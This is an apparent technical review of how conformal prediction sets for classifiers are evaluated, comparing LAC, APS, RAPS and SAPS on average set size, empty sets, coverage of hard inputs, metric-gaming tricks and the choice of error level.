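The multiple criterion prefers the second classifier, even though that classifier returns more false labels and doesn't reflect that one of the tied labels is 1.5 times as likely as the other. Vovk and colleagues call this "strategic behaviour". They compare the criteria that avoid it (N, S, OE and OF) to proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For these four criteria, scoring labels by their true probabilities is always optimal.

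The choice of criterion also changed the ranking in their own experiment on handwritten digits. Scores based on estimated label probabilities did better on observed fuzziness, while scores based only on the top label did better on unconfidence, except when the probability estimates were very unreliable. A third kind of score, a ratio of distances to neighbouring examples, did best on both.

Wang and colleagues show the effect of the same strategy with 1,000 labels. They derive a score only from the goal of avoiding sets with more than one label. Because that goal penalises the second label and none after it, each set contains either just the top label or all 1,000. On ImageNet with ResNet152-v2, only 24.9% of the sets had more than one label, the lowest share of any method tested, but the average set held 249 labels.

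They keep the goal, though, arguing that any set of two or more labels may require a person to step in, so adding a second label matters much more than adding a third. Their proposed score therefore balances the share of multiple-label sets against average size. Its sets averaged 2.48 labels and 37.0% of them had more than one, compared with 2.27 and 46.6% for LAC. With about 0.2 more labels per set on average, about ten more images in every hundred get a single label. That looks worthwhile if a person must review every longer set, but not if each label means extra work for the user, such as running a test to rule it out. Vovk and colleagues themselves accept that criteria open to strategic behaviour may turn out to be useful.

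### Empty sets

An average set size below 1 means that some sets are empty. With LAC, this happens when the error level α is larger than the model's own error rate. Returning the top label for every input would then exceed the coverage target, so the threshold tightens until some inputs get no label. In the running example, the top label is right 85.2% of the time. At α = 0.25, LAC returns the top label for every easy input and nothing for any hard one. The average size is 0.80 and the coverage is 78.4%, which is above the 75% target because of ties.

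Vovk and colleagues call an empty set a "superefficient" prediction. When two classifiers tie on the multiple or excess criterion, they prefer the one with more empty sets. They reason that an empty set is a useful warning of an unusual input. Because an empty set always misses the true label, the coverage guarantee keeps these warnings rare, so they consider more of them better. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) adds that if 20% of sets are empty at α = 0.2, which would be unusual, the empty sets account for nearly all the permitted errors, so most of the remaining predictions should be right.

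How well an empty set warns of an unfamiliar input depends on the error level, α. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applied LAC to a model that classifies the spectra of astronomical events, and included spectra from outside the model's known classes, for which every label is wrong. At α = 0.2, 40% of these spectra got an empty set, about twice the rate that the guarantee allows for spectra from known classes. At α = 0.1, 77.5% got a single label, which looks like a confident answer but is wrong.

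Other methods produce empty sets by design. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) uses them to flag outliers. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) scores a label by how typical the input is of that label's examples, instead of by the label's probability given the input. Those probabilities must add up to 1, so even a photograph unlike anything in the training data gets a most likely label. A typicality score can be low for every label at once, so the method returns an empty set for unfamiliar inputs and a large one for ambiguous inputs. However, it learns each class separately, which makes the boundaries between classes less precise.

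*MAPIE* (2022), which describes the software library of that name, explains that empty sets mark uncertain cases under LAC but indicate low uncertainty under randomised APS. The running example shows this at α = 0.25, where LAC gives empty sets to all the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, while randomised APS gives them to 23.5% of the easy inputs and none of the hard ones. So a high share of empty sets does not by itself show that a test set is unusual.

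Empty sets can also make a worthless method look good. In the running example at α = 0.1, non-randomised APS covers 96.4% with an average of 1.60 labels. Emptying one set in 15 at random, whatever the input, lowers coverage to 90% and average size to 1.49, which is smaller than the 1.53 of randomised APS. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar method for numerical predictions, the "Prejudicial Trick", which shortens the average interval while keeping marginal coverage. Counting empty sets would not always reveal the trick, because it also works with very short intervals instead of empty ones.

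In one of Vovk and colleagues' own examples, minimizing average set size seems to lead to the wrong behaviour. Two inputs are equally common, and each has three labels of almost equal probability. At an error level of 2/3, the classifier with the smallest average size returns two labels for one input and nearly always none for the other. The classifier that does best on the excess criterion returns one label for each. The averages are almost identical, at about 1. Vovk and colleagues present this as a defect of the excess criterion, but most users would probably rather have the classifier that returns one label for each input.

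Boman thinks that empty sets do not spoil average size as a metric, because they are frequent only when the error level is higher than necessary. This explanation fits LAC and strict error levels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments at α = 0.05, fewer than 0.01% of sets were empty for every method except RAPS, which reached about 0.1%. Boman's explanation doesn't fit randomised APS, which leaves 6.5% of sets empty in the running example at α = 0.1, even though that level is below the model's error rate of 14.8%.

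Evaluations usually count an empty set as size zero, which is harmless if they report the share of empty sets beside the average. But many deployed systems would show the top label instead of nothing, and their evaluation should make the same substitution before measuring size and coverage. In the running example, this substitution turns randomised APS into the non-randomised version.

### Set size as a measure of information

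Researchers often take a drop in average set size as a sign that a model has learned something useful about its inputs. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives this interpretation a mathematical basis. It examines the drop in average size between two classifiers with the same coverage target, where the second receives more information than the first. For example, the first might receive only a blurred photograph, and the second the blurred photograph plus the missing detail.

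They start from a penalty for a set Γ when the true label is Y:

$$\ell_\lambda(Y,\Gamma) = |\Gamma| + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \notin \Gamma\}$$

The loss is 1 for each label in the set, plus 1/λ if the set misses the true label. If λ = 0.2, including a label of probability p adds 1 to the loss and reduces the expected loss from a miss by 5p, so including it is worthwhile if p is at least 0.2. In general, the set with the lowest expected loss contains every label with probability at least λ, which is the kind of set LAC returns.

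The lowest achievable average penalty measures the remaining uncertainty about Y. The amount by which extra information lowers this penalty measures what the information is worth at that λ. Averaged over all λ from 0 to 1, this worth equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Zhang and Bates prove that, up to terms for model error and any difference in actual coverage, the drop in LAC's average size lies between the information's worth at two values of λ, the probability cut-offs of the two classifiers. They also prove that, up to similar terms, a degraded version of the information can't shrink the sets more than the original does.

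Shannon's measure averages over every possible cut-off, while a drop in set size reflects only the cut-offs near those in use. Two features can therefore carry the same Shannon information and still shrink the sets by different amounts at 90% coverage.

Zhang and Bates tested the bounds on 11 datasets, three of them synthetic, and found that violations shrank as samples grew. They then added features to a classifier one at a time, choosing each by how much it shrank the sets, by Shannon information, by accuracy or at random. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images with 100 labels, LAC sets averaged 12.7 labels across the stages of adding features when features were chosen by set size, 13.8 by Shannon information, 12.9 by accuracy and 14.2 at random. Zhang and Bates acknowledge that measuring the results by set size favors choosing by set size. On one synthetic dataset, choosing by set size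 gave 75.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for Shannon information.

The theory covers only LAC and APS, and its bounds are looser for APS. On real data the true probabilities are unknown, so Zhang and Bates substituted the model's own estimates, which assumes that the model makes no error. They describe those results as corroboration, not strict validation. With few calibration examples and many labels, the bounds can become too wide to be informative, and a degraded feature can appear to help more than the original. The results also do not extend to comparing score functions. If RAPS gives smaller sets than APS on the same model, the inputs still carry the same information.

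## How the smallest average can hide poor coverage of hard inputs

In Manokhin's test, LAC had smaller sets than randomised APS even though it covered slightly more. Theory predicts this, because if a model's probabilities are correct, no method with the same coverage has a smaller average set size than LAC. But LAC achieves this by covering easy inputs more often than the target and hard inputs less often, and marginal coverage and average set size don't measure that difference.

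### Why a single cut-off gives the smallest sets

Write p(y | x) for the true probability of label y given input x. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that among all classifiers with coverage of at least 1 − α, the smallest average set size belongs to

$$C^*(x) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge t \,\}$$

The cut-off t is the same for every input, and its value makes coverage exactly 1 − α. (If ties leave no such value, the classifier has to randomise at the cut-off.)

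Vovk and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a score function gives the smallest average size at every error level α if and only if it never ranks a less probable pair of input and label ahead of a more probable one. APS follows this order among the labels of one input but not across inputs. In the running example, non-randomised APS gives the top label of an easy input a score of 0.98 and the fourth label of a hard input a score of 0.90. It therefore admits the fourth label first, although that label has a probability of 0.14 and the top label has a probability of 0.98.

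Both proofs use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the best way to test one hypothesis against another. Adding label y to the set for input x increases the set's size by one and coverage at that input by p(y | x). Adding the pairs (x, y) with the highest p(y | x) first, and stopping at the coverage target, therefore gives the smallest average set size.

To prove it, let C be any other method and consider this product for one input and one label:

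$$\big(\mathbf{1}\{y \in C^*(x)\} - \mathbf{1}\{y \in C(x)\}\big)\,\big(p(y \mid x) - t\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

If only C\* includes the label, the first factor is 1 and the second is at least zero. If only C includes it, both factors are negative. If both methods include it or neither does, the product is zero. Summing over labels and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(C^*) - \mathrm{cov}(C) \;\ge\; t\,\big(\mathbb{E}|C^*(X)| - \mathbb{E}|C(X)|\big)$$

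If C covers at least as often as C\*, the left side is zero or negative, so C\* can't have a larger average size than C. The argument also works for randomised methods if the probability of including a label replaces the indicator.

Here is the full shopping list for the running example, in which 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard:

| Label | Probability | Adds to coverage | Adds to average size | Total coverage | Total size |
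|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 0.98 | 78.4% | 0.8 | 78.4% | 0.8 |
| Hard, first | 0.34 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 85.2% | 1.0 |
| Hard, second | 0.24 | 4.8% | 0.2 | 90.0% | 1.2 |
| Hard, third | 0.18 | 3.6% | 0.2 | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| Hard, fourth | 0.14 | 2.8% | 0.2 | 96.4% | 1.6 |
| Hard, fifth | 0.10 | 2.0% | 0.2 | 98.4% | 1.8 |
| Easy, second | 0.02 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 100.0% | 2.6 |

At α = 0.1, LAC stops after the third row. It returns one label for every easy input and two for every hard one, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 labels. These figures assume a threshold computed from the true distribution. With a finite calibration set, the threshold would land on the fourth row about half the time, because the first three rows cover exactly the 90% target.

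The theorem requires correct probabilities, as *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) notes. If the model's probabilities are wrong, LAC still reaches its coverage target, but it adds labels to its sets in the wrong order, and another score may give smaller sets.

### Where the misses go

LAC's 90% coverage in the running example is a weighted average of 98% on easy inputs and 58% (0.34 + 0.24) on hard ones. The table compares LAC with three other methods at α = 0.1. The RAPS row uses randomisation, with λ = 0.1 and $k_{\text{reg}}$ = 1.

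| Method | Labels, easy | Coverage, easy | Labels, hard | Coverage, hard | Overall coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1.00 | 98% | 2.00 | 58% | 90.0% | 1.20 |
| RAPS, randomised | 0.96 | 94% | 2.89 | 74% | 90.0% | 1.35 |
| APS, randomised | 0.92 | 90% | 4.00 | 90% | 90.0% | 1.53 |
| APS, not randomised | 1.00 | 98% | 4.00 | 90% | 96.4% | 1.60 |

Randomised APS gives easy inputs their top label 91.8% of the time and an empty set otherwise, so their coverage is 0.918 × 0.98 = 90%. A hard input always gets its top four labels, whose probabilities add up to 0.90. The average set size is 0.8 × 0.918 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.53.

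The RAPS threshold is 0.94. An easy input gets its top label 95.9% of the time. A hard input always gets two labels, and it gets the third when 0.58 + 0.18u + 0.2 is at most 0.94, where u is the random number. This happens 88.9% of the time. The rank penalty puts RAPS between APS and LAC in both average set size and unevenness of coverage.

LAC does better than randomised APS on the two usual measures, with the same marginal coverage and 22% fewer labels per set on average. But LAC's sets miss the true label for 42% of hard inputs, compared with 2% of easy ones and 10% overall. Hard inputs are only 20% of the total but account for 84% of the misses.

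Non-randomised APS, in the last row of the table, has the largest sets, but they are exactly the sets that LAC would return with a target of 96.4%, as the fifth row of the shopping list shows. By the theorem, their average size of 1.6 is the smallest possible at that coverage. So LAC's poor coverage of hard inputs depends on the target as well as on the score function.

The 1.6 labels are also the smallest average possible without randomisation if every kind of input must be covered at least 90% of the time. The review *Set-valued classification* (2021) distinguishes limiting the error on average from limiting it for each input. In the second problem, each input can be solved separately by taking the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, which is one label for an easy input and four for a hard one. The resulting average is 0.4 labels, or a third, larger than LAC's. Randomisation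 reduces the difference to 0.33 labels by returning no label for some easy inputs.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction with an accumulated-probability score approaches the solution to the second problem as the model approaches the true distribution. Its limiting conditional coverage may not be exactly 1 − α, because the probabilities of whole labels rarely sum to exactly that value.

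*A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction* (Bach, 2025) explains the difference between controlling marginal and conditional coverage by how many labels a miss counts as (1/λ in Zhang and Bates' penalty). If that number is the same for every input, the result is a single probability cut-off, as in LAC, which Bach points out controls only marginal coverage. To control conditional coverage, the number has to depend on the input.

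In the running example, LAC's sets at α = 0.1 are optimal if one miss is as bad as 4.2 to 5.6 extra labels. Giving hard inputs four labels is optimal only if a miss is as bad as 7.1 to 10 extra labels. Covering exactly 90% of easy inputs is optimal only if a miss is as bad as about 1.02 extra labels, at which point giving the top label and giving nothing are equally good. Requiring equal coverage therefore means counting a miss on a hard input as at least about seven times as bad as a miss on an easy one. Only some users would agree with that weighting.

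Bach's method learns the best sets for every trade-off between size and coverage at once, picks a trade-off for each input from the estimated probabilities, and can then use split conformal prediction to guarantee marginal coverage. In his experiments on synthetic data, methods that optimised marginal coverage had poor conditional coverage. In another synthetic comparison, with 24 labels, the usual softmax loss did better than his new loss on a measure that combines size and coverage, which suggests the choice of trade-off matters more than the training loss. He doesn't claim to get around the impossibility of guaranteeing conditional coverage.

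Coverage can be even lower for rare labels than for hard inputs. Sadinle and colleagues describe a problem with two classes, one of which makes up 95% of the data. Each input is a single number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for the common class and +1 for the rare class. At 90% overall coverage, the classifier with the smallest average set size covers about 94% of the common class but only about 9% of the rare one. They prove that if each class has to reach its own coverage target, the best classifier has the same form but a separate cut-off for each class.

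### Evidence from real models

In the running example, APS's sets are on average only slightly larger than LAC's. The gap can be much wider with many labels, and early work on ImageNet mostly tried to shrink APS's sets. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) introduced RAPS and reported sets that were often five to ten times smaller than those of a baseline that used only rescaled probabilities. *Conformal prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) introduced SAPS and reported that it reduced the average set size from 20.95 labels with APS to 2.98.

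A reduction of that kind need not worsen coverage of hard inputs. When the probabilities are correct, APS's extra labels make coverage more even. But with a real network and 1,000 labels, APS includes many of the extra labels because it has to add up hundreds of tiny, unreliable probabilities to reach the threshold. Removing those labels can make sets smaller and coverage more even, and the SAPS paper reports small sets and better conditional coverage than RAPS. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, which studies image classifiers that work from text descriptions of the labels, describes the older trade-off, in which APS covers subgroups of the data better than LAC but produces large sets.

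*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) tested methods on 1,081 plant species, where a minority of the species supplied most of the data. Standard conformal sets averaged only 1.57 labels, but coverage was below 50% for 421 species (39%). Calibrating each species separately left no species below 50% but raised the average set size to 780 labels, 72% of all the species. The sets probably grew this large because a species with very few calibration examples gets an infinite threshold and so appears in every set.

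The count of 421 may overstate the problem if many species have only a few test examples, since one or two misses can then push a species below 50%. Even so, the gap between 1.57 and 780 is large, and neither extreme is much use to a botanist. The paper proposes methods that fall between them, including one with a parameter that sets the balance. It also finds that lowering α for the standard method is an inefficient way to help the poorly covered species. Optimising for coverage by class gave better coverage at the same set size, presumably because many of the labels added by a lower α go to species that were already well covered.

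*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) compared versions of RAPS at α = 0.1 on two medical image datasets. On OrganAMNIST, which contains organ scans, the model's top label was right about 93% of the time, so a method could meet the 90% coverage target by returning only that label. The version of RAPS tuned for small sets returned more than one label for only 10 of 17,778 images, and 6 of those 10 sets contained the true label. A version tuned for even coverage returned more than one label for 1,244 images. Its average set size was 1.09, and its coverage was at least 94% at every set size with enough examples to measure.

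The paper treats the 60% coverage of the ten sets as a safety gap, but ten sets are too few to measure a rate, since six hits are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The other figures are more informative. The second version marked 7% of images as uncertain, where the first had marked almost none, and its sets averaged about 0.09 more labels per image. Part of that increase also went toward raising overall coverage from 93.2% to 95.7%.

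In the same comparison, LAC's coverage is 80.5% on OrganAMNIST and 73.0% on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images. The test sets are too large for chance to explain such a shortfall from the 90% target. Either the implementation has a fault or the test images differ from the calibration images, so LAC's average set size of 0.74 on PathMNIST doesn't count in its favour.

### For and against the smallest average

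One argument for LAC is that its sets contain more correct diagnoses for the same number of tests. Suppose each label in a set means a laboratory test, every test costs the same, and every missed diagnosis does the same harm. For 1,000 patients like the inputs in the running example, LAC's sets require 1,200 tests and include the correct diagnosis for 900 patients. If randomised APS were limited to 1,200 tests, its coverage would fall to 75% for both kinds of patient, and its sets would include the correct diagnosis for about 750. Most of the difference comes from easy patients, who under APS would often not get the one test that almost certainly settles their case.

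Defenders of LAC can also argue that equal coverage does little for the inputs it is supposed to help. A set with four of the five possible labels rules out only one. A two-label set that contains the true label 58% of the time may be more useful to someone who can follow up on it. No method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions, so how evenly APS covers different inputs depends on the quality of the model, just as the small size of LAC's sets does.

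These arguments are sound if the user accepts marginal coverage as the goal, but the main objection is to that goal. A person with a hard input is told that the sets contain the correct label 90% of the time, but the rate for inputs like theirs is 58%, and the model's probabilities could have shown that the input was hard. On easy inputs, an ordinary classifier's single guess is already right 98% of the time, so the set matters most on hard inputs, where LAC's coverage is worst. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that minimising size under a marginal guarantee alone can behave poorly, and that targeting conditional coverage is often better.

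Uneven coverage also makes overall coverage sensitive to the mix of inputs. If the share of hard inputs rose from 20% to 50% after calibration, while the label probabilities for each kind stayed the same, LAC's coverage would fall to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%. Randomised APS would stay at 90%, although its average size would rise to about 2.5 labels. A hospital would see this kind of change if it started to receive more difficult cases. LAC therefore suits applications where the mix of inputs is stable and each extra label adds a burden. Where the mix may change, or where each person relies on the set for their own case, randomised APS seems worth the extra third of a label it adds on average in the running example.

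One compromise is to keep the score function but compute a separate threshold for each group of inputs. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) estimates each input's difficulty by transforming it, sorts the inputs by difficulty into groups of equal size, and calibrates each group separately. In the running example, separate randomised thresholds for easy and hard inputs would give LAC the same coverage and average size as randomised APS.

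Calibrating each group separately can still leave hard inputs poorly covered if the groups aren't based on difficulty. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed the Tilted Mondrian method, warn that two groups can have equal coverage while large gaps remain in finer subgroups, such as men and women within one occupation. In the running example, suppose that 20% of inputs are hard in group A and 80% in group B. Calibrating LAC separately gives both groups 90% coverage. In group A, as before, hard inputs have 58% coverage. Group B has too few easy inputs to reach 90% with the same cut-off, so it needs a lower one, which gives hard inputs 88% coverage. Two people with identical hard inputs can then get different sets because they belong to different groups.

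Their method raises the scores of the better-covered group within each subgroup and lowers those of the other, while keeping the guarantee for each group as a whole. They treat any growth in set size as the drawback. They also derive a limit on how much any method can narrow such gaps while keeping group coverage equal.

Average set size can mislead in a similar way when we use it to compare groups. Gao and colleagues point out that one group can have smaller sets overall only because more of its members are easy to predict, even if its sets are larger than the other group's within every subgroup. They recommend comparing set sizes on a population where both groups have the same mix of subgroups.

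### Smaller sets by pure chance

LAC at least saves labels by looking at the inputs. The "Prejudicial Trick", from *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, saves them at random, and it works with any conformal method. Choose a number p between 1 − α and 1. With probability 1 − p, return an empty set whatever the input is. Otherwise return the method's usual set at the stricter error level

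$$\alpha' = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{p}$$

Coverage is p(1 − α′) = 1 − α, exactly as promised.

The paper illustrates the trick with two doctors who estimate recovery times. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three-quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the remaining quarter, chosen at random, "zero years". Both are right for 60% of patients. Bob's intervals average 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years against Alice's 4, so he looks better on coverage and average size taken together, even though he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once.

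The trick doesn't always work. Let G(u) be a method's average set size at coverage u. The trick shortens the sets if, for some p,

$$p \, G\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{p}\right) < G(1-\alpha)$$

If u is the stricter coverage (1 − α)/p, this becomes G(u)/u < G(1 − α)/(1 − α). Labels per unit of coverage must be lower at some higher coverage level than at the target. Bob's case meets the condition, because five years for 80% is 6.25 years per unit of coverage, and four years for 60% is 6.67. If G is smooth, it is sufficient that a small increase in coverage above the target adds fewer labels per unit of coverage than the average up to the target.

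LAC with correct probabilities never meets the condition, because it adds the labels that give the most coverage first, so each further step needs at least as many labels per unit of coverage gained as the one before. In the running example, LAC uses 1.33 labels per unit of coverage at 90%, 1.50 at 93.6% and 1.66 at 96.4%. The minimum-size theorem leads to the same conclusion more directly. It applies to randomised methods too, so no method can average fewer than 1.2 labels at 90% coverage.

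Non-randomised APS returns the same sets at any target from 90% to 96.4%, so using the stricter level doesn't make its sets larger. That is why emptying one set in 15 cut its average size to 1.49 in the earlier example. Emptying sets doesn't reduce the average size of randomised APS at this target, because it uses an average of 1.7 labels per unit of coverage and the next unit requires 2.8.

The paper's synthetic examples show the same pattern. When a numerical outcome has bell-shaped errors and the interval is centred, the trick always increases the average length, because the interval already covers the most probable values first. In another example, the errors cluster around −20 and +20 with almost nothing between them, but the model assumes a single bell curve. The interval has to span the empty middle before it covers much, and after that, extra coverage adds little length. At α = 0.2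 and p = 0.96, the trick cut the average reported length from 21.9 to 21.3. The trick therefore tends to work when the model is wrong about the shape of the data, and if emptying sets at random makes a method look better, the method was including labels it didn't need.

The paper tested classification with RAPS on ImageNet, using α = 0.1 and p = 0.95, after adding a large bias to the model's raw outputs for 300 classes. For ResNet-50, leaving 5% of the sets empty and raising coverage on the rest to 94.7% cut the average size from 302.09 labels to 290.29, with overall coverage still at 90%. Because of the bias, nearly every set has to hold the 300 favoured classes before the useful labels, so the higher coverage adds only about 3.5 labels, while the empty sets lower the average by about 15. Nobody would deploy a classifier with 302 labels per set. The experiment shows that leaving some sets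 empty can give a smaller average size at the same marginal coverage, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary methods benefit from something like this. On an undamaged model with sets of two or three labels, the higher coverage would probably add more labels than the empty sets remove.

For numerical predictions, again with deliberate bias, the trick shortened the average interval on nine of ten datasets. On a bicycle-rental dataset, the average length fell from 20.46 to 19.59.

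The other usual checks don't reliably detect the trick either. It improved scores on seven of the ten efficiency criteria of Vovk and colleagues, but worsened the sum of p-values, fuzziness and observed fuzziness. These three add up p-values across labels, so they reflect set sizes at every error level and are harder to improve by tuning a method to one level. For ResNet-50, the sum of p-values rose from 213 to 239.

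The paper grouped the people or records in its regression datasets in 15 ways and measured the coverage of the worst-covered group each time. The trick raised this coverage in twelve cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it slightly in one. The largest gain was from 75.5% to 81.8%. Coverage usually rises because the trick empties the same share of sets in every group, while the stricter level helps poorly covered groups most. If the original method has conditional coverage at every error level, the trick keeps it. A method can therefore pass a check for conditional coverage even though it gives one person in twenty, chosen at random, an empty set.

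The paper proposes a further measure, interval stability, to catch this. It asks how much the size of the set for one input varies when the same algorithm runs repeatedly with the same calibration data:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(|C(X)| \,\big|\, X, \text{calibration data}\big)\big]$$

Despite its name, a high value means instability. In the running example, it is 0 for LAC, 0.06 for randomised APS, and 0.25 for non-randomised APS with the trick. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the paper reports 0.07 for RAPS and 11.86 with the trick. (Its own formula for the trick, p(1 − p) times the average squared set size, gives at least 4,400, so the published figures must be on another scale. They are still comparable with each other.)

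A value above zero doesn't prove that a method uses the trick, because randomised tie-breaking and retraining part of the method on each run also produce some instability. On one dataset, a method that retrains its estimate of local difficulty scored 1.41, higher than the trick's 1.23. A value of zero is even weaker evidence that a method is sound. If the trick used a reproducible random number, the compromise mentioned earlier, the same patients would get nothing on every run and the measure would be zero. It would also be zero for LAC, which uses no randomness but covers only 58% of hard inputs.

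## Reporting results across error levels

In the running example, LAC covers 58% of hard inputs at an error level of α = 0.1. At other levels its sets change, and so do its average size and its coverage of hard inputs. Most papers report results at α = 0.1 and 0.05, and some add 0.01. These values are conventions (0.05 is also the usual significance level in statistics). Reporting more than one is useful because, as Boman points out, if average size at one freely chosen level decided the comparison, anyone could win by choosing a very loose level, where sets are small or empty.

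### The running example at four levels

In this table both methods randomise, which gives them exactly the target coverage:

| Error level | LAC, average size | LAC, coverage of easy inputs | LAC, coverage of hard inputs | APS, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 98% | 8% | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 98% | 58% | 1.53 |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 98% | 83% | 1.68 |
| 0.01 | 2.10 | 99% | 100% | 2.18 |

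At α = 0.05, LAC gives one label to every easy input and three to every hard one, for 93.6% coverage. Adding the fourth label for a random half of the hard inputs raises coverage to 95%. Without randomisation, every hard input gets the fourth label, so the average size is 1.6, overall coverage is 96.4% and coverage of hard inputs is 90%. Seven of those 90 percentage points come from the way LAC handles ties, so a reader who saw only the 90% figure might overestimate how well LAC treats hard inputs at this level.

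LAC's coverage shortfall on hard inputs shrinks from 72 percentage points at an error level of 0.2 to 32 at 0.1 and 12 at 0.05. But stricter levels also allow fewer misses. The ratio of LAC's miss rate on hard inputs to the allowed rate falls much less, from 4.6 at 0.2 to 4.2 at 0.1 and 3.4 at 0.05.

Real classifiers behave in much the same way. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* tested four score functions on nine ImageNet classifiers, with 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for testing, and took medians over 100 random splits. It sorted the test images into 50 groups by difficulty and found the group with the worst coverage. For LAC, averaged over the nine classifiers, that group's coverage was below the target by 65 percentage points at α = 0.2, 53 at 0.15, 30 at 0.1 and 12 at 0.05. The group's miss rate was between 3.4 and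 4.5 times the error level at all four levels. Reporting the shortfall in points only at 0.05 therefore makes LAC's coverage look much more even than reporting it at 0.1.

The gap in average set size between LAC and APS can shrink or widen at stricter error levels. In the last column of the running example, it falls from 0.46 labels to 0.08 because the model's probabilities are correct. On ImageNet with ResNet50 it widens, with LAC averaging 1.47 labels and APS 34.62 at α = 0.1, compared with 2.59 and 80.43 at α = 0.05.

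### Levels looser than the model's error rate

LAC returns empty sets when α exceeds the model's error rate. The ImageNet experiments test nine classifiers at four error levels, which gives 36 combinations. LAC averages less than one label per set in 13 of them, and these are exactly the 13 in which α exceeds the classifier's error rate. ViT-H-14, for example, classifies about 88.5% of images correctly. At α = 0.2 its sets average 0.85 labels, so at least 15% of them are empty.

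At these levels, set size also no longer indicates how hard an image is. For the eight classifiers with error rates below 20%, LAC's sets at α = 0.2 tended to get smaller as the images got harder, because the hard images were the ones that received empty sets. The exception was ResNet18, which is wrong about 30% of the time.

The usual error levels become less informative as models improve. Boman's ResNet-50 classifier is right on 96.93% of test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with ten labels. Its error rate of 0.0307 is below both usual levels, 0.1 and 0.05. At either level, a method that hits its target exactly covers fewer images than the classifier's single best guess. Such a method can cover more images than the best guess only at levels below about 0.03.

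### What a stricter level costs

Sets grow faster and faster as α shrinks, because each further point of coverage has to come from less probable labels. In the running example, the last labels LAC adds to reach its target have a probability of 0.24 at α = 0.1, 0.14 at α = 0.05 and 0.02 at α = 0.01. An error of 0.01 in the model's estimate hardly matters when the probability is 0.24, but it is half the value when the probability is 0.02.

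Dividing the growth in average size by the growth in coverage gives the number of extra labels that a user has to consider for each additional true one. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 with LAC costs about 5 labels per additional hit with ViT-H-14, 21 with ResNet50 and 114 with ResNet18. This is a reasonable way to choose a level. Someone who would check up to 50 labels to avoid one miss gains by moving from 0.1 to 0.05 with ResNet50 and loses by it with ResNet18. (These are averages over the whole step. The last labels before 0.05 cost more.)

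For APS with ResNet50, the same step adds about 880 labels for each additional hit, and most of those labels have tiny, unreliable probabilities. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, which introduced SAPS, first adjusted each classifier's confidence on held-out data with temperature scaling, a standard method. Its APS sets for a ResNet50 averaged 12.29 labels at an error level of 0.1 and 25.99 at 0.05, around a third of the sizes above. The two papers may have used differently trained versions of the network, so temperature scaling may not explain all of the difference.

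### How much calibration data a strict level needs

The threshold is finite only if ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is at most n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 calibration examples at α = 0.1, 19 at 0.05 and 99 at 0.01. At that minimum, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single unusual example can set it. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* calculates that with ten examples at α = 0.1, true coverage is below 80% for 10.7% of calibration sets, and it cites earlier advice to use at least several hundred examples.

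With 1,000 calibration examples, the Beta distribution for true coverage has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points at α = 0.1, 0.69 at 0.05 and 0.31 at 0.01. As a share of α, these are 9%, 14% and 31%, so relative precision is worse at stricter levels. At α = 0.01, the true miss rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Matching the relative precision that 1,000 examples give at α = 0.1 takes about 2,100 examples at 0.05 and 11,000 at 0.01.

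Using a separate threshold for each label multiplies the number of calibration images needed. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per label, which is enough for a finite threshold at an error level of 0.05 but not at 0.01, where every prediction set would contain all 1,000 labels. Calibrating with 100 images per label would take 100,000 labelled images.

### Reading one table at two levels

These are the average set sizes that the ImageNet experiments found at α = 0.1 and then at 0.05:

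| Classifier | Accuracy | LAC | RAPS | SAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 69.9% | 3.66 → 9.14 | 9.50 → 16.15 | 5.03 → 14.71 | 13.82 → 29.63 |
| ResNet50 | 80.8% | 1.47 → 2.59 | 2.68 → 5.08 | 1.89 → 5.20 | 34.62 → 80.43 |
| ResNet152 | 82.3% | 1.35 → 2.27 | 1.82 → 4.26 | 1.64 → 2.96 | 26.82 → 62.79 |
| Swin-V2-B | 83.9% | 1.24 → 1.88 | 2.08 → 3.59 | 1.76 → 2.97 | 7.63 → 23.89 |
| EfficientNet-V2-M | 85.1% | 1.18 → 1.76 | 1.60 → 2.85 | 1.40 → 2.31 | 17.52 → 38.56 |
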